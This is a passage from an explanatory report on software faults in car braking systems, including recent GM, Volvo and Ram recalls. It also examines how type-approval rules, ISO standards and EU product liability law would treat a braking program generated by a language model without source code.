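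The second fault occurs only when the driver brakes lightly at low speed while turning sharply over a bump or dip, such as the end of a driveway. Motor1's *GM Recalls 67,000 Chevy Blazer EVs And Cadillac Lyriqs* quotes the recall report, which attributes the failure to "a momentary release and reapplication of the brakes" that can cause an error in the slip calculation. Normal braking returns when the driver next presses the pedal. GM has not published the code, but some arithmetic shows why a bump is hard for an ABS program to interpret.

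Take the wheel from the monitor example, with a load of 4,000 newtons, a radius of 0.3 metres and a moment of inertia of 1 kg m². In light braking at 2 m/s², the road pushes back on each tyre with about 800 newtons. If a dip briefly cuts the load on one wheel to 500 newtons, a dry road can supply at most 400. The brake is now too strong for that wheel, and its rim slows at:

a = (800 − 400) × 0.3² / 1 = 36 m/s²

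At 18 km/h, the wheel reaches 20 percent slip in about 28 milliseconds, or about three cycles of a 10-millisecond loop. The slip is real, but the road isn't slippery, and the wheel can take full braking again a moment later. In a sharp turn, the four wheels already have different speeds, so the program's estimate of the car's speed is less certain. Briefly releasing the brake would be reasonable, as long as the program quickly detected that the wheel had recovered.

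Ordinary driving would rarely reveal such a fault. If the average recalled car had been on the road for one year at an hour a day, the 24 complaints would amount to about one per million hours of driving. A team driving 100 test cars for eight hours a day would then wait three and a half years, on average, for a single case. Drivers don't report every incident, so the true rate may be several times higher, but waiting for the fault would still be impractical. *GM Recalls Over 67,000 Cadillac and Chevrolet EVs Over Software Glitch* (Tobias, 2026) reports that GM's engineers eventually reproduced it in tests. They presumably used the garage crash and the complaints to decide which manoeuvres to try.

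GM also changed its estimate of how many cars had the defect, from 1 percent in 2024 to 100 percent in 2026. Every car with the same program has the same error, so 100 percent fits a software fault better. The 1 percent may have been an estimate of how many cars would ever meet the conditions that trigger the error.

A Lyriq that loses braking may not have this fault. NHTSA is separately examining GM's eBoost brake system, which the Lyriq and many other models use. GM had described the failure of a spindle, a mechanical part, and said that drivers would lose brake assistance only after the car had come to a complete stop. But some drivers reported losing it immediately, and the agency wants further analysis. A sudden loss of brake assistance could therefore come from software, hardware or something nobody has identified. The second recall is also incomplete, because the update for 2023 and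 2024 Lyriqs was not ready when GM announced the recall.

### A bad update at Volvo and a lost function at Ram

In June 2025, Volvo recalled hybrid and electric cars in which the driver could press the brake pedal and get no brake pressure. Volvo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025) traces the affected cars to version 3.5.14 of the brake module's software, released on 25 April 2025. Volvo filed the report on 12 June, 48 days after the release.

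The fault appeared in driving modes that slow the car with its electric motor when the driver lifts off the accelerator. According to InsideEVs, it occurred after the car coasted downhill for at least 1 minute and 40 seconds without the driver touching either pedal, so a shorter test would have missed it. At 30 km/h, coasting for that long takes more than 800 metres of continuous slope, which many test tracks don't have. An emulator running at 33 times real time would reach the fault in about three seconds, but only if someone thought to test such a long coast.

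Volvo counted 11,469 affected cars in the US and 1,986 in Canada. Cars from 2020 to 2024 were affected only if they had received a replacement brake module, presumably because the replacement carried the new software. This pattern is by itself strong evidence of a software fault, because an older car with a replacement module and a new car share few parts of the same age but ran the same program.

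Volvo attributed the failure to a faulty software modification that prevented brake pressure from building up. An engineer with the source code could compare version 3.5.14 with its predecessor and look for a change that affected these driving modes. The recall description identifies the release that introduced the error but not the mistake in the code, so outsiders can't tell why pre-release tests missed it.

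In September 2024 the carmaker Stellantis recalled nearly 1.5 million Ram pickup trucks worldwide because their ABS software could shut down stability control, though the brakes still worked. AP's *Stellantis recalls 1.5M Ram trucks to fix software bug* (2024) reports that the company knew of no crashes or injuries.

The US recall covered 1,227,808 trucks, according to Edmunds' *More Than 1 Million Ram Pickup Trucks Are Being Recalled*. The oldest dated from October 2017, almost seven years before the recall. Stability control acts only when a truck begins to skid, so a driver might not notice for a long time that it had stopped working. If the truck skidded and crashed in that period, investigators would also have to establish whether stability control was already off or had acted and failed to prevent the accident.

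### Which steps depended on source code

Manufacturers usually disclose their findings in more detail than their investigative methods, so the middle column of this table is partly inference for the recalls.

| Case | Steps that used source code, design documents or engineers' knowledge | Steps that used only vehicle data and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota, NASA | Static analysis, models of the software, the list of possible causes | Examination of pedals, electromagnetic tests, crash recorder data |
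| Toyota, Barr | Tracing what Task X did, finding the gaps in the fail-safes, calculating the stack | Observing test cars after the task had stopped |
| GM, 2024 | Finding the false slip detection and correcting it in software that GM itself provides | Crash reports, field data, establishing the speed and road conditions |
| GM, 2026 | Finding the error in the slip calculation | The garage crash, 24 complaints, reproducing the fault |
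| Volvo, 2025 | Identifying the faulty modification | Tracing the fault to one software version, testing which models had it |
| Ram, 2024 | Finding the error in the ABS module's program | Build dates that show which trucks might have it |

The right-hand column would change little for a program without source code. GM's engineers could still drive over the same bump, and Volvo's could still sort the cars by software version if the company had recorded which binary each car received.

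Engineers could also do some of the work in the middle column on a binary. A tool such as StackAnalyzer calculates stack use from machine code, though someone would have to supply a limit for recursive functions. Engineers could also search for bits like the one in Barr's theory. If the braking program kept 16 kB of variables, an emulator could flip each of the 131,072 bits in turn, simulate one second of driving, and finish in a little over an hour. This would produce a list of addresses where one changed bit disables the brakes or the monitoring. An engineer would still have to work out what each address holds before deciding how to protect it.

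Machine generation would weaken Volvo's method the most. If a generator had rewritten the whole program for version 3.5.14, engineers could still tell from the release date when the fault was introduced, but they would have no short list of changes to search.

Engineers' knowledge is also hard to replace. The second GM investigation began because a technical expert did not accept a low-speed garage crash as an ordinary accident. An engineer who has worked on a slip calculation may remember that it handles bumps badly, and may suspect it when a report mentions a driveway. Engineers would have that kind of knowledge of a generated program only if they had studied it before anything went wrong.

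## What approval rules and liability law require

Neither the UN regulation on car brakes nor the US braking standards forbid a program without source code. Both mainly require tests of how the car behaves. The UN regulation also requires the manufacturer to explain the design, though in less detail than ISO 26262's traceability rules require. If the brakes injured someone in the EU, a new liability law would make it risky for the manufacturer not to understand its own program.

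### UN Regulation 13-H

In countries with type approval, an authority must approve a new model before the manufacturer can sell it. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 13-H* (2023) sets the braking rules for passenger cars. A technical service, a testing body designated by the authority, tests a sample car and reviews the manufacturer's documents.

One basic test is a stop from 100 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, gives the required average deceleration as 6.43 m/s². The example car reaches 8 m/s² on a dry road, so a program that wasted nearly a fifth of the available braking would still pass. Other tests cover ABS on slippery roads and on roads with more grip under one side of the car. None of these tests involves braking after three seconds in a hairpin bend, so they would probably miss the fault that caused the hairpin crash.

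Annex 8 of the regulation covers complex electronic control systems, in which a higher-level function can override another. ABS overrides the brake pressure that the driver applies, so the annex would probably apply to the braking program. It requires the manufacturer to provide:

- a simple explanation of every control function
- a list of all inputs and outputs, with their ranges
- diagrams of the units, connections and signals
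- identification of the hardware and software versions
- an outline of the software's architecture, and the names of the design methods and tools
- an explanation of how the system stays safe after a fault

The manufacturer also has to analyse how the system would respond to each relevant fault. It can keep this analysis but has to let the technical service inspect it.

Source code is not on the list, but a manufacturer that had only 120 kB of unexplained bytes could not outline the architecture. A list of functions and state variables, checked against the binary, might be enough for the outline. The manufacturer would have to name the language model as a tool, but the annex doesn't restrict the choice of tools. If asked, the manufacturer must also show "some evidence" of how it determined the implementation of the system's logic. The specification, the provenance record and any proofs could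 count as evidence, although the annex doesn't specify how much is enough.

The manufacturer must also state that its strategy will not make the brakes unsafe when nothing is broken. In the hairpin, the program released the brakes even though every component worked, so this statement would have been false even if the manufacturer had made it in good faith.

The technical service checks normal operation against the manufacturer's own specification, unless a regulation sets a particular test. The authority can also have the service simulate a fault inside a unit by applying the signals that a faulty unit would send. Because the annex treats an ECU as a single block for this purpose, a tester could imitate one that wrongly releases the brakes without reading any of its program, and check whether the rest of the system responds as predicted in the fault analysis.

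These requirements come from the 01 series of amendments, and a newer 02 series exists. In May 2026 the UK proposed that the 02 series also require an explanation of how the strategy keeps the car safe and a description of the plan for validating it. The technical service would have to assess both. GlobalAutoRegs listed the proposal as under informal review.

### Software updates

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) covers software updates. According to itemis' *UNECE R156*, a software vendor's guide, a manufacturer can't get type approval without an audited system for managing updates. The manufacturer must be able to prove which software version runs on which type of vehicle, and whether an update affects the approval.

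Manufacturers can track versions with an identifier called an RXSWIN, which starts with the number of the relevant regulation. UL, a testing company, gives the example of RX79 for steering software, which falls under Regulation 79. UL adds that the manufacturer must be able to restore the previous state if an update fails.

A manufacturer can meet these requirements without source code, because a hash identifies a binary regardless of how it was made. The manufacturer could easily show what the two-bit correction to the slip routine affects, but doing the same for a complete regeneration would be much harder.

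### Self-certification in the United States

In the United States, the manufacturer certifies that a car meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), and no authority approves the car before sale. NHTSA can buy cars and test them afterwards.

FMVSS 135 covers the brakes of passenger cars and other light vehicles. It requires a stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres, or within 85 metres if ABS has failed. These tests measure how the vehicle behaves, regardless of how the manufacturer wrote the program.

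FMVSS 126 covers electronic stability control. In its main test, a machine turns the steering wheel sharply one way and then the other while the car coasts at about 80 km/h. One second after the steering ends, the car must be rotating at no more than 35 percent of its peak rate. If NHTSA asks, the manufacturer must also provide a system diagram, a logic diagram and a short explanation of how the system works. It must also discuss how the algorithm uses its inputs to limit understeer, in which the car turns less than the driver intends. If the braking program included stability control, the manufacturer would therefore have to understand at least that part of it.

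A manufacturer that decides a car has a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days, describe the defect and offer a remedy. It must also submit regular data on complaints, injuries and warranty claims. During an investigation, NHTSA can demand documents and answers. In its letters, the agency typically asks for the manufacturer's assessment of the cause and of how the failure happens.

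A manufacturer can truthfully say it doesn't know the cause of a failure and may still have to recall the vehicles. In a 1975 case about wheels on GM trucks, a US appeals court held that a record of failures can establish a defect even if nobody has identified the engineering cause. The remedy still has to work, and an engineer who can't find the cause of a brake release will struggle to show that an update has removed it.

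| Rule | Test of behaviour | Explanation of the design |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 13-H | Stopping, ABS and simulated faults | Functions, software outline, tools and fault analysis |
| UN Regulation 156 | Safe handling of failed updates | Update process, versions and effects on approval |
| FMVSS 135 | Stopping distance, including with failed ABS | None comparable to Annex 8 |
| FMVSS 126 | Stability in a sudden manoeuvre | System and logic diagrams, use of inputs, on request |
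| US defect rules | None | The defect and its remedy, plus answers to NHTSA's questions |

### ISO/PAS 8800 and the next ISO 26262

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, such as a neural network that recognises pedestrians, rather than of software written by AI. It addresses errors of AI elements in the car and how to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. According to its scope statement, it offers no specific guidance on software tools that use AI methods.

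ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover the braking program because the program contains no trained model. If the car used a neural network to estimate road grip and passed the result to the program, the standard would apply to the network. The language model that wrote the program would come under ISO 26262's rules for tools, and the program itself under the rules for ordinary software.

The current edition of ISO 26262 dates from 2018. ISO has been preparing a third edition, expected around 2027, so the standard's treatment of AI tools could still change. Neither edition is a law, but a court could consider them when deciding how much safety people are entitled to expect.

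### The EU's new liability directive

Type approval doesn't protect a manufacturer from claims for compensation. The EU's main law on defective products is now *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council*. Under it, an injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The EU directive explicitly treats software as a product. A recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law's purpose, excludes "the mere source code of software" because it is information. The directive therefore covers the binary in the car, and a manufacturer can't avoid liability on the grounds that it has no source code.

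A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider any recall and, if the product was designed to prevent damage, any failure to do so. Such products would include ABS. According to a recital, a court should be able to find a product defective without examining it if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. For a software error, that series could include every car with the same binary.

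The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text used 9 December, but the old law covers only products placed on the market before that date, so neither law would have covered a car first sold on 9 December. The EU corrected the date in May 2026.

Member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. About four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress. Germany published its act on 27 October. Ireland had still not published a draft in early December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Where a state is late, an injured driver may have to rely on the old national law,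 which lacks the directive's new help with evidence.

The UK is considering a similar change. In October 2026, its Law Commission proposed treating software as a product, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). The commission's final report is due in late 2027.

### Disclosure by a manufacturer that can't explain its binary

Suppose the driver in the hairpin crash sues. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The event data recorder might show that she pressed the brake and the car barely slowed. She could then ask for the binary, the specification, the test results, the provenance record and complaints from other drivers. The court can protect trade secrets, but it can't refuse disclosure merely because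 the evidence is technical.

The manufacturer can't disclose source code that never existed, so its absence shouldn't count as a refusal. But a court can require evidence to be presented in an "easily accessible and easily understandable" form if the cost and effort are proportionate, and a 600-page listing of instructions would hardly qualify. It is less clear whether a court could order the manufacturer to reverse engineer the program. The work would be affordable, at 300 hours and $30,000, but the directive's recitals refer to documents that a party creates by compiling or classifying information it already has, and an explanation that nobody has worked out is new information.

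*EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Denmark's draft product liability law lets courts order that new documents be made from existing information. Finland's draft limits orders to how existing evidence is presented and does not allow fines to enforce them.

German courts can also order disclosure from third parties, including suppliers and software providers, as A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains. The driver might therefore obtain records from the company that runs the language model showing how the braking program was generated, although that company can refuse to reveal its trade secrets. The court can appoint an expert to examine highly sensitive material such as source code, with access at first limited to the other side's lawyers.

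### When a court presumes a defect

The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. However, a court must presume that the product was defective if any of the following applies:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered.
- The claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary circumstances or foreseeable use.

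A car that barely slows when the driver brakes on a dry road could count as an obvious malfunction. If the evidence is less clear, the driver can use another presumption, for cases that are too complex to prove. She must show that, despite disclosure, proving the defect or its link to the crash is excessively difficult, and that the defect or the link is likely. The court must then presume whichever of them she can't reasonably prove.

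If the manufacturer can't explain its binary, the claimant would have a stronger argument that the defect is excessively difficult to prove. She can hardly be expected to find out why the program released the brakes if the manufacturer's engineers, with the specification and the test equipment, don't know. The manufacturer could reply that her expert can reproduce the failure on a second ECU without understanding any of the program's instructions, as the engineers did in the hairpin example. That reply might defeat her claim of excessive difficulty, but only by showing her a direct way to prove the defect.

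Even if an unreadable program makes a defect difficult to prove, the driver must still show that one was likely. That would be hard if the recorder showed no braking before the crash. The level of difficulty required may also vary by country, since Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties".

The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions, sometimes without explaining the program. If the car had saved the program's inputs, engineers could replay them and show that the program had applied full pressure. A proof that the program never releases a brake without real slip would also help, if the proof's assumptions matched the car. Without such evidence, the manufacturer could offer little beyond general test results, which don't show what happened in this crash.

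### The manufacturer's defences

A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after sale. This defence doesn't apply if the defect came from software under the manufacturer's control, including an update or the lack of one needed for safety. Most manufacturers can still send software to cars they have sold, so they keep that control.

Another defence applies if complying with a legal requirement caused the defect. Regulation 13-H doesn't require the program to release a brake on a wheel that isn't slipping, so type approval wouldn't provide this defence for the hairpin crash.

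The development-risk defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Freeman and colleagues list nine states that have kept it in their laws or drafts, including Germany and the Netherlands, while Finland's draft leaves it out. The test is objective, so it isn't enough that the manufacturer's engineers couldn't read the program. Engineers could have found the unsigned division by testing every permitted pair of speeds, so the defence would almost certainly fail for that fault. It might succeed more easily for a fault that depends on rare interrupt timing, but the driver could answer that engineers already know how to prove properties of machine code with interrupts.

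A supplier that made the braking software has one further defence if the defect is due to the car's design or the carmaker's instructions. If the carmaker had specified the faulty sensor rule, the supplier could use this defence for that defect. It would be harder to use for the unsigned division, which the generator introduced. The carmaker would remain liable to the driver for both defects. The language model provider's liability is less certain, because the model is itself software but isn't a component of the car.

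Contract terms can't limit what the driver recovers, though a court can reduce the amount if she was partly at fault, for example by driving too fast. She normally has three years to sue after she learns of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but no more than ten years from when the car was placed on the market. A manufacturer would therefore need to keep the records of each program version, and an emulator that can still run it, for at least ten years after selling the last car with that version.
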